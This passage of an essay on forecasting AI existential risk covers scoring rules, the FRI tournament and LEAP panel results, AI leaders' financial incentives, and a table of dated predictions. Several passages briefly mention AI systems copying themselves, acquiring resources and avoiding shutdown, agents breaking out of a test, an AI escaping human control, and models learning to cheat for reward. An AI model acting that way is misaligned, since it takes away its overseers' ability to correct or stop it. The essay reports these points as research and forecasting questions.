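| 70% | (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 | (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 |

One event is a poor test of forecasting skill, because something with a 20% chance still happens one time in five. Researchers therefore average scores over many questions.

The Brier score also rewards honesty. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely and says so can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If they instead claim to be certain it will happen, they can expect 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30, which is worse.

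Scoring no longer gives forecasters a reason to be honest when the question is human extinction. If extinction happens, nobody is left to work out the scores. If it doesn't, the best score always goes to whoever said zero, even if the real risk was 30%. The scores also differ little. A forecaster who said 1% scores 0.0001 and one who said 10% scores 0.01, a difference that a single ordinary question could outweigh.

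Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose a substitute called reciprocal scoring. Organisers divide highly accurate forecasters into teams and ask each team to predict another team's median forecast. The results are available within days, even if the question is about 2100. If the teams cannot collude, the best way to predict what another careful team will conclude is to study the question carefully. But two teams that share a mistake will still predict each other very well, so the method cannot reveal errors that good forecasters have in common. Karger and colleagues call it a "silver standard" and advise caution.

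### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in AI, nuclear war, biological threats or existential risk in general. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. The organisers paid bonuses for persuasive explanations and for accurate predictions of other participants' forecasts.

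The all-cause medians below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. A catastrophe here means that at least a tenth of humanity dies within five years.

| Event by 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median expert |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% (AI specialists) |

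Superforecasters and specialists disagreed more about AI than about any other danger. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is below every limit in Jones's table of acceptable risks, but for someone with a γ of 3, even infinite wealth would not justify the specialists' 3%. Musk's 10–20% is at least 26 times the superforecasters' figure and more than three times the specialists'.

Participants argued for four months, but few changed their minds. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find this puzzling if participants were calmly weighing evidence, because each side should have learned something from the other. They find it less puzzling if participants mostly looked for support for what they already believed, and did so more freely when no result would embarrass them in their lifetimes. As evidence, they report that participants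 who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. These participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

The first finding is ambiguous, because someone who expects the danger to come from systems far more capable than those of 2022 should give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The second finding does suggest poor judgement of other people, though not necessarily of AI.

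The format may also explain part of the stalemate. Participants who commented on the announcement described teams of about a dozen people, mostly under anonymous usernames, and waits of over a week for a reply. One said they had forgotten the original argument by the time the reply came. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

The experts were also not a neutral sample of their fields. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The effective altruism movement has long treated AI as a leading threat, so some of the gap between experts and superforecasters may reflect their different levels of involvement in it.

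A side experiment on the public casts some doubt on all small probability estimates like these. People gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, thought that experts and superforecasters would be much less suggestible, since most had considered the subject or were used to probabilities. That seems right, but even a tenfold effect would matter when the estimates in dispute are 0.38% and 3%.

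Participants who best predicted other people's forecasts tended to give lower estimates of every risk. This mildly supports the low figures, but these participants may just have held typical views. Most people assume that others think roughly as they do, so anyone with typical views will predict other people's forecasts well without special knowledge of AI.

### Which forecasts came true

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

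| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in dozens of subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A forecast of 2.3% for the Olympiad result gets a Brier score of 0.95, and a forecast of 8.6% gets 0.84. Both are close to 1, the worst possible score, so the experts' forecast was only slightly better.

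How badly do these results reflect on the superforecasters? If the four were independent, their figures would imply a chance of

0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 1 in 32,000

of seeing them all. But the same advances in language models lie behind all four, so anyone who missed those advances would have missed every result. If the results always occurred together, the chance could be as high as 2.3%. The truth is somewhere between the two, and nobody should count this as four separate failures.

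Forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology. Their better record on AI may therefore partly reflect enthusiasm for their own subject.

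Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but it still did not clearly beat extending the trend, which requires no theory of intelligence.

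The correlation between a person's short-run accuracy and their estimate of each long-run risk was close to zero, so accuracy did not show whose views on extinction deserve more trust, as the institute had hoped it would. This counts against dismissing worried experts as bad forecasters, and equally against thinking that the superforecasters' mistakes about AI discredit their low estimates of risk. It is a weak test, however, because only some of the 38 questions concerned AI, and the rest covered topics such as bioweapons and solar power.

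The length of time involved is another reason for caution. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. A forecast made in 2022 about 2100 covers a period about 95 times as long as 300 days. Skill at 300 days may carry over to such forecasts, but there is hardly any evidence that it does.

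### The search for a deciding question

The institute's next study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, brought together 22 people with opposed views to find out why they disagreed. Researchers call this kind of project an adversarial collaboration, because opponents work together on a test that both accept as fair. The concerned group, all experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

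Participants looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers, known by 2030, would most change their estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, or a similar group of testers, would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that answering one of the top cruxes would narrow the gap of twenty percentage points by only about one point on average.

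The figure is so small partly because good evidence can move both sides in the same direction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that testers found such a system, and that the concerned group went from 20% to 26% and the sceptics from 0.12% to 1%. The sceptics' estimate would be about eight times higher, but the gap would have grown from about 20 points to 25. METR's account of the Hugging Face attack in August 2026 is close to what the question describes, though agents that break out of a test have not necessarily shown they could survive a serious attempt to switch them off.

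The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being in that time. Many sceptics therefore thought AI could do serious harm, but they expected large changes to take much longer, which would leave more time to correct mistakes. The disagreement is about speed at least as much as safety, which suggests that Ruth and Viktor's dispute over waiting is more central than the 10% they share.

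### A panel that answers every month

A tournament records opinions from one year, but opinions about AI may change within months. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year survey meant to track those changes. The panel began in the summer of 2025 with 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in the AI industry. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. Not everyone takes part each time, and LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts.

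In the eighth round of LEAP, in April and May 2026, experts and superforecasters forecast when AGI would arrive. The survey defined AGI as a system on the market that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of that occupation's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median year of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

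Those years apply only if AGI arrives before 2100, which the median member of each group gave an 80% chance. If the experts' medians are treated as one person's beliefs, the unconditional chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 50%, or 40%, and it doesn't reach 50% until about 2057. The experts were also predicting when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be later than its arrival. A system that automated AI research but could not match a good lawyer would fail the test, although it might be the most dangerous system anyone had built.

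Heads of AI companies expect much faster progress than the panel does. The panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), contrasted its forecasts with laboratory leaders' predictions that human-level or superhuman AI would arrive between 2026 and 2029. The report originally added that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world of 2030 would most resemble a "rapid" scenario, which matched some of those claims. Many people would quote that figure as the probability that the leaders are right.

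It isn't a probability at all, as the blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed. The survey had asked what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid" in 2030. Suppose a person thinks rapid progress is 20% likely, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% to choose it otherwise. The best answer is then

0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 15% = 30%,

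half as high again as the person's real belief. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, and others probably did too. The institute corrected its report. One of the critics added that even the "slow" scenario includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher by 2030, so a respondent who expected less than that had no suitable option.

The 23% figure isn't enough to judge how likely the leaders' timetable is, but the experts' forecasts for AGI are still much later than that timetable. Even assuming that AGI arrives this century, the experts gave it only a 25% chance of arriving by 2039. At most a small minority of the panel can share the leaders' expectation of human-level AI before 2030, unless "human-level AI" means something much easier than the AGI in the question.

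AI progress has already exceeded or nearly reached some of the panel's forecasts. In its eighth round, LEAP asked for forecasts of METR's time horizon, which measures the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That exceeded the public's forecast and was about 20 minutes below the experts' and 25 minutes below the superforecasters', with seven months of the year remaining.

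The median expert did not expect a horizon of eight hours until 2030, while superforecasters expected it by 2028. Getting there from 3.1 hours takes about 1.4 doublings, so even if each took a full year, a model would reach eight hours before the end of 2027. The experts' forecast therefore implied a sharp slowdown, just after a single model had doubled the record.

*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute's report on the panel's fourth round, gives the institute's judgment that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives another example. In the summer of 2026, leading forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous open questions in mathematics,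 before the end of the year. In September, OpenAI claimed a result on the one about the equations of fluid flow.

Panellists have changed their views slightly. They rate AI's effect by 2040 on LEAP's ten-point scale of technological importance, where 8 is the technology of a century, such as electricity, and 9 the technology of a millennium, such as farming. Between the first and eighth rounds, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. The superforecasters, who in 2022 had expected slower progress than the experts, now give slightly earlier dates for both AGI and the eight-hour horizon.

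### The panel on dangers and benefits

LEAP's ninth round, which closed in June 2026, covered how much the pace of AI matters for its dangers. Panellists considered a slow version of 2030, in which AI is a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, again meaning that over a tenth of humanity dies within five years.

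| By | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These figures include disasters that 90% of people would survive, so the chance of extinction should be lower. But they leave out a permanent loss of control in which few people die.

Panellists who expected fewer deaths often argued that smaller accidents would lead governments to act in time, which is the argument for dealing with AI's risks as they arise. The panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the American government cut off foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. This didn't count because the question covered only initial releases, and the models were already on the market.

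The tenth round, which ended on 7 July, covered benefits. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert forecast that American life expectancy would reach 95 by 2100 with rapid progress and 85 with slow progress, up from 79 now. Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria would kill half a million people in 2050 instead of 1.65 million. Rich economies would grow by 5% a year in 2050, with a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%.

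This is a large upside, though smaller and slower than the one in Jones's model, where 10% growth begins immediately. Panellists also expected average life satisfaction to stay at about 5.5 out of 10, however fast AI advances. If extra wealth would do so little for people, it can't justify much extra risk, though the longer lives might.

### From mistakes about speed to the chance of catastrophe

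People who have underestimated AI progress for years should probably expect future advances sooner than they now do. Some conclude that these forecasters must also have underestimated the danger, which further assumes that forecasters will keep making the same mistake and that faster progress makes catastrophe more likely.

The first is plausible but uncertain. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a disagreement among specialists. Some treat the errors since 2022 as one large surprise, after which forecasters may be no more likely to guess too low than too high. Others suspect the forecasting method is at fault. Superforecasters usually start from how often something has happened before and adjust a little for present circumstances, but people who trusted the big idea that more computing power keeps producing better AI did better on this subject. Forecasters were wrong in the same direction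 repeatedly, even though they had chances to adjust in between, which favours the second explanation.

For the second premise, the ninth round provides a direct estimate. Suppose a person holds the median expert's views and thinks rapid progress is 20% likely. The chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is then

0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%.

If the same person learns that progress is faster than expected and raises their probability of rapid progress from 20% to 60%, their estimate of the danger becomes 6.8%. Certainty about rapid progress would raise it only to 10%. Correcting a large mistake about speed might double or triple the estimate, which is important, but it would not bring a typical panellist's estimate up to Christiano's or Yudkowsky's.

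The 10% is a guess that nobody has scored. It describes the risk in worlds where AI progress is rapid, not how much risk rapid progress would cause. Those worlds might also have fiercer competition between governments, which could account for part of the extra risk. Slowing AI down without reducing that competition would then help less than the table suggests.

Other results suggest that beliefs about how fast AI will advance explain only part of people's worry. In the 2022 tournament, the participants most and least concerned about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run indicators, according to a passage quoted beneath the institute's announcement, but they disagreed about what would follow. In the eighth round of LEAP, superforecasters expected AGI slightly sooner than experts did, yet 70% of them thought AI would be good for the United States over the next twenty years, compared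 with 58% of experts.

The forecasting errors could also bear on AI risk for a reason unrelated to the speed of progress. If starting from past frequencies fails for AI progress, it might fail for AI risk too, since humanity has no record of living with machines more capable than itself. This is the best reason to distrust the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate. But the same approach worked well on many of the tournament's other questions, where dramatic events stayed as rare as usual. The accuracy check also found no sign that people who avoided the errors were more worried, although it included few AI questions.

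AI systems that make forecasts will not resolve this soon. They now match the best humans on short-run questions, but *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that they have underestimated AI progress too. When told to assume fast progress, they raise every AI-related estimate without working out what would follow from that assumption.

More of the 2022 questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have declared by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. If he has, the superforecasters will score 0.98 and the experts 0.83. The superforecasters will again have underestimated the speed of AI progress by more than the experts did.

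Questions about smaller harms bear more directly on the danger. LEAP asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave it a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happens at all, a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031, which together imply about 16% by 2031. Superforecasters, whose 2022 estimate of extinction risk was lower than the experts', gave 70% by 2050. If anything, they think such an event is more likely than the experts do, so its occurrence would not show which group was right about extinction. The groups disagree about whether people would recover from it and learn enough to prevent a worse one, and no tournament has yet found a way to score that.

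## Leaders' interests and their earlier predictions

Nobody has found a way to score forecasts of catastrophe, so many people rely on the judgement of the leaders who know the technology best. Those leaders' fortunes and reputations depend on what the public believes about AI. Several have also made predictions specific enough to check.

### How founders rate their own chances

People who start businesses tend to overrate their chances. Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988), in *Entrepreneurs’ Perceived Chances for Success*, surveyed 2,994 Americans who had recently become business owners. They asked each owner for the odds, out of ten, that their own business would succeed, and then for the odds of "any business like yours".

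| Answer | Own business | Any similar business |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 8.1 | 5.9 |
| At least 7 out of 10 | 81% | 39% |
| 10 out of 10 | 33% | 11% |

Only 5% of the owners thought their own odds of success were worse than those of similar businesses, while 68% thought they were better. Owners with little education, experience or capital were about as confident as those who were well prepared. Earlier studies had found that fewer than half of new businesses lasted five years under the same owner, though some of the owners who left will have sold at a profit.

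On average, the owners' answers imply a 19% chance of failure for their own business and 41% for a similar one. If the heads of AI companies understated their chance of a disastrous failure by the same ratio, a stated 10% would mean a chance of about 22%. This is only an illustration, because nearly half of these owners were in retail, and a failed shop mostly harms its owners and workers.

The economists Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo tested a similar tendency with real money in 1999. Small groups of students decided, without consulting one another, whether to enter a market with room for two to eight of them. The successful entrants shared $50, the others lost $10 each, and anyone who stayed out got nothing. The entrants therefore broke even as a group if five more people entered than the market had room for. Success depended on chance in some rounds and on puzzle or quiz scores in others.

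More students entered when skill mattered. The increase was greatest among students who had volunteered after hearing that skill would earn them money, and in those rounds the entrants usually lost money as a group. They had a fair idea of how many others would enter, but they seem to have forgotten that the others had also volunteered because they thought they were skilled.

Founders of AI companies may be making the same mistake when they assume that they are the careful ones. OpenAI's early backers did not trust Google with the technology. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) recounts how Anthropic's founders then left OpenAI because they doubted that it would develop AI safely. Each group may have been right about the company it distrusted, but some of its rivals also started companies because they thought they would be more careful.

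Such results could have explanations other than overconfidence. Some economists think people like to bet on their own competence even when they judge it correctly. In later experiments, too many people entered mainly when the task was easy, and they stayed out when it was hard because they assumed that others would do better. Controlling a superintelligence is presumably hard, so we would expect from those experiments that too few companies would attempt it, unless the founders find the task easier than other people do.

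### Who builds and who warns

People who think a technology is hopeless or intolerable seldom lead companies that build it, and the people who fear it most are drawn to studying its dangers. As a result, the two groups can disagree even if everyone is honest and equally well informed.

Imagine that the true risk of catastrophe is 20%, and that a third of capable people estimate it at 10%, a third at 20% and a third at 30%. Everybody in the lowest third is willing to build AI, half of the middle third is, and nobody in the highest third is. The rest go into safety research. The average estimates are then

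builders: (10% + ½ × 20%) / 1.5 ≈ 13%

safety researchers: (½ × 20% + 30%) / 1.5 ≈ 27%.

The safety researchers' risk estimate is twice the builders', though nobody has lied or reasoned badly. An outsider would underestimate the risk by listening only to the builders and overestimate it by listening only to the safety researchers.

Amodei doesn't fit this picture, because he puts the chance of a very bad outcome at 25% and builds AI anyway. Someone who expects AI to be built regardless can treat the danger as a reason to take part. Whether people choose to build AI may therefore depend less on how dangerous they think it is than on how much they trust themselves to handle it, and the studies of founders suggest the most caution about that self-trust.

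### What each side stands to gain

Leaders' largest financial interests favour building AI. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after the biggest initial public offering in history. Amodei and his six co-founders hold about 10% of the company, worth roughly $150 billion at the offer price of $83 a share, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). An even split would give each about $21 billion. They sold 23.6 million shares in the offering for just under $2 billion, so nearly all their wealth still depends on the company's future. Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The pledge weakens the motive of personal enrichment, but a higher share price would still give them more to donate.

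Outside shareholders cannot easily force the founders to hurry. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* reports that a special class of shares gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and that a separate trust can elect most of the board. The company's spending commitments put more pressure on them. Anthropic has committed to about $901 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $71 billion due within a year of September. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion. Four such quarters would bring in $68 billion, so the company needs either further growth or investors' money to meet its commitments.

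Much of the $901 billion will go to companies that make chips or run data centres, and some of these suppliers also own part of Anthropic, their customer. The chipmakers Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC joined Google and Microsoft in buying $26 billion of Anthropic shares alongside the offering. After the offering, Amazon owned 14.7% of the company and Google 13.7%. A slowdown would hurt both Nvidia's chip sales and its investment in Anthropic. Huang calls the worries about AI made up and Amodei takes them seriously, but both profit from the same growth.

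OpenAI has a similar interest, since it may sell shares to the public as early as 2027. LeCun has one too. He left Meta in late 2025 to start a company working on an alternative to language models, so he benefits if investors believe language models have reached their limits.

People who warn about AI have less money at stake, though what they do stand to lose may matter just as much to them. Safety researchers often depend on donors or employers who think the danger is serious. Yudkowsky has argued for over twenty years that superintelligence would be lethal, and he would lose much of his reputation if he changed his mind. Bengio runs a non-profit, LawZero, that needs funding to build his Scientist AI. Cooper and colleagues' results are a reason to discount his optimism about Scientist AI also.

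Both sides also spent heavily on the American elections of November 2026. Leading the Future, a group that wants light federal regulation, spent at least $54 million, and Public First, which wants stricter rules, spent more than $63 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Andreessen backs the first group. Brockman gave it $25 million and planned to give another $25 million, but backed out after OpenAI's employees protested. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found in the election commission's records that Amodei gave $1 million to Public First. Anthropic also gave millions to a related non-profit, on condition that it spend none of the money on elections.

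The two groups fought hardest over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law and ran for Congress. Public First spent $15 million supporting him, Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him, and he lost the primary. These donations are good evidence of what each donor wants from the law, but much weaker evidence of how likely the donor thinks a catastrophe is, because a company can also support or oppose a rule because of its effect on competitors.

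### Whether the warnings are marketing

Sceptics suspect that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful, or to get rules that newcomers cannot afford to follow. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* about two months before the share offering. Some readers took it for a marketing ploy, according to Alberto, who disagrees partly because Amodei was calling for safety regulation long before he had any power to shape it.

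The companies with the most AI to sell are not the ones that use fear most, which suggests that fear doesn't sell AI. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, said in 2023 that he was not at all worried about AGI showing up. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, has called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped. *Genius Makers*, by the journalist Cade Metz, describes a 2014 meeting at which Zuckerberg tried to get Musk to tone down his warnings. Zuckerberg believed such talk was bad for business, and he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do the world harm.

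Anthropic's prospectus provides a more direct test, because its purpose was to sell shares. It still told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The list of risks takes up over a quarter of the document. SpaceX had listed its risks in 38 pages out of more than 250, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. But the length is weak evidence of sincerity, because companies have to disclose serious risks and investors who have read a warning find it harder to sue.

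In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. He thinks it plays down both the danger and its willingness to make sacrifices for safety. Anthropic would hardly have said so little about extinction to investors if it thought the subject attracted them. But this also means that its message varies with the audience, which is a reason to trust each version a little less. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, adds that the company lists Amodei's reputation among the risks to shareholders.

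Marketing doesn't explain why some people have given up jobs or risked money to be free to warn about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. Hinton gave up his job at Google to speak freely.

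The suspicion about regulation has more basis, at least for OpenAI. In May 2023, Altman asked the US Senate to license the most powerful models. A year later, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most expensive models. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. OpenAI said such rules should be federal. That is a respectable position, but a company that only wanted to appear to support regulation could have said the same. Musk supported the bill even though it would have covered his own company.

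Sincere concern and self-interest would mostly lead Anthropic to behave the same way. A company that feared AI would ask for rules that bind everybody, and so would a company that wanted to hold back its competitors. The two motives would lead to different behaviour when caution means that Anthropic alone falls behind. It has accepted small setbacks of this kind, such as its 14-day wait and a six-week delay in training. Mowshowitz reads the filing as a statement that Anthropic will not slow development on its own. He also finds that the company's central business plan is recursive self-improvement, and that it expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. This is awkward for Amodei, who wants legal limits on recursive self-improvement.

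On the day the shares began trading, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" over safety and not to give in to business or political pressure, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The promise is easy to keep while Anthropic is ahead, but it would be harder if a rival had a better model.

### What a motive does to an argument

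A motive lowers the weight of a person's word by making it easier to explain why they would say the same thing if they didn't believe it. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that a leader does or doesn't privately consider AI dangerous. A leader who does would warn the public with a probability of 80%, and one who doesn't would do so with a probability of 20%. After hearing a warning, the listener should be

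0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 80%

sure that the leader means it. If warnings were good for business, so that an unworried leader would give one 60% of the time, the figure would fall to 57%. If a warning cost the speaker a job, few people would give one, say 30% of those who were worried and 1% of those who weren't. The listener could then be 97% sure.

Reassurances also have to be weighed against the speaker's interests. The head of a chip company would probably deny the danger whether or not he had thought carefully about it, so Huang's denial is weak evidence about the danger, or even about what he believes.

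Sincerity shows only that the speaker believes the claim. An argument is as good as its premises and logic, whoever makes it. Researchers who have never met Christiano can test his argument that rewarding high scores teaches models to cheat, and Andreessen's investments don't affect whether his claim that AI cannot have dangerous goals is true. People who dismiss either man because of his interests have not checked whether he is right.

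A leader's motives matter more when outsiders cannot check the evidence. Amodei believes that an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk, and he bases this partly on work inside his company. Listeners have to rely on his judgement of that work, so his interests are relevant. Outside evaluators with full access to the laboratories would reduce the need for trust.

Interests can also affect which sound arguments people hear. Anthropic has a strong incentive to explain why a careful company should stay at the frontier of AI development, but little incentive to look for the best case that it should shut down. Even if each of its arguments is sound, a reader could still get a one-sided picture from them.

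### Predictions that have come due

Critics on each side tend to quote the other side's worst predictions. To be fair to both, the table below includes only predictions that were about AI or automation, gave a date, were specific enough to check, and had come due by the end of November 2026. A claim that AI will never do something counts as due once AI has done it.

This rule leaves out some of the best-known forecasts. Amodei said in January 2025 that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things", as quoted in Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. The period for that forecast ends with 2027. He also warned that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, which means between March and September 2027. Altman expects AGI before President Trump's term ends in January 2029.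 He also wrote that in 2025 "we may see" the first AI agents join the workforce, which no outcome could have proved wrong.

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three others published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI escapes human control. One of its forecasts was about SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI systems fix bugs in real software.

| Who and when | Warns of catastrophe? | Prediction | Due | Result |
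|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, Nov 2016 | Not until 2023 | It is "completely obvious that within five years" AI will do better than radiologists, though "it might be ten" | Nov 2021, or Nov 2026 | Wrong. AI reads some kinds of scan well, but hospitals still need radiologists |
| Musk, Apr 2019 | Yes | He is "very confident" of "autonomous robotaxis" from Tesla "next year" | End of 2020 | Wrong. A small service began in June 2025, with a safety monitor in each car |
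| LeCun, Jan 2022 | No | A model trained on text will "never" learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table | When a model does so | Wrong. Models answered such questions within about a year |
| Christiano and Yudkowsky, Feb 2022 | Yes | An AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad: 8% (Christiano), "at least 16%" (Yudkowsky) | July 2025 | It happened, so both were too low, Christiano more so |
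| Musk, Dec 2024 | Yes | It is "increasingly likely" that AI will exceed any single human's intelligence | End of 2025 | Wrong on any demanding reading |
| Zuckerberg, Jan 2025 | No | Meta and others will "probably" have an AI that works as a "midlevel engineer" | End of 2025 | Partly right. AI wrote a lot of code, but engineers had to supervise it |
| Amodei, Mar 2025 | Yes | AI will be "writing 90% of the code" in "three to six months" | Sept 2025 | Wrong for the industry as a whole |
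| *AI 2027*, Apr 2025 | Yes | AI agents score 85% on SWE-bench Verified | Mid-2025 | Too high. The best score was about 75% |

Some optimists and some pessimists expected too much of AI, and others in both groups expected too little. Those who expected too much include Musk and Amodei, who warn of catastrophe, and to a lesser extent Zuckerberg, who doesn't. LeCun expected too little, and so did Christiano and Yudkowsky, who are among the most worried people in the debate.

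Leaders' interests explain some of the pattern. Musk was selling cars, and Amodei and Zuckerberg were promoting AI that writes code. All three predicted that their products would improve faster than they did. But Hinton had no radiology business to promote. He told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and meant only the analysis of images. Radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, and decide which scans to take, so a machine that reads images better doesn't replace them.

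A prediction can also miss narrowly without being wrong about where the technology is going. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026. If that is accurate, Amodei's prediction was about a year early for his own company and much further off for others. LeCun was wrong about his example, but he could reply that answering a written question about a table isn't the same as understanding the physical world. His larger claim has no date, so his error about the example doesn't settle it.

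Kokotajlo's group has graded its own scenario. It found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the events it had described without numbers were on schedule. In the scenario, AI far exceeds human ability by the end of 2027, 32 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, that would take

32 / 0.65 ≈ 49 months,

which moves the date to about May 2029. The authors were wrong by a third about the pace, and correcting the error delays their scenario by less than a year and a half.

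Eight rows are too few to rank anybody, and they probably make the leaders look like worse forecasters than they are, because people remember spectacular mistakes. The rule also isn't quite neutral, because people who expect little change make few dated predictions, and a prediction of "never" can be proved wrong but not right. The forecasting panels, which all answered the same questions, are a better guide to the pace of progress, though they mostly expected AI to advance more slowly than it did. Averaging the panels' forecasts with those of the company heads might well give better predictions than relying on either group alone.

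### What larger studies found

Prominent experts have a poor record of predicting politics as well. From the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 people who commented on politics and economics for a living. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) he reported that they did slightly worse than someone who gave every possible outcome the same probability. Famous experts did worse than obscure ones. About 15% of the events the whole group called impossible happened, and about a quarter of those it called certain didn't. This is a reason to distrust both LeCun's "effectively zero" and Yudkowsky's near certainty, whatever one thinks of their arguments.

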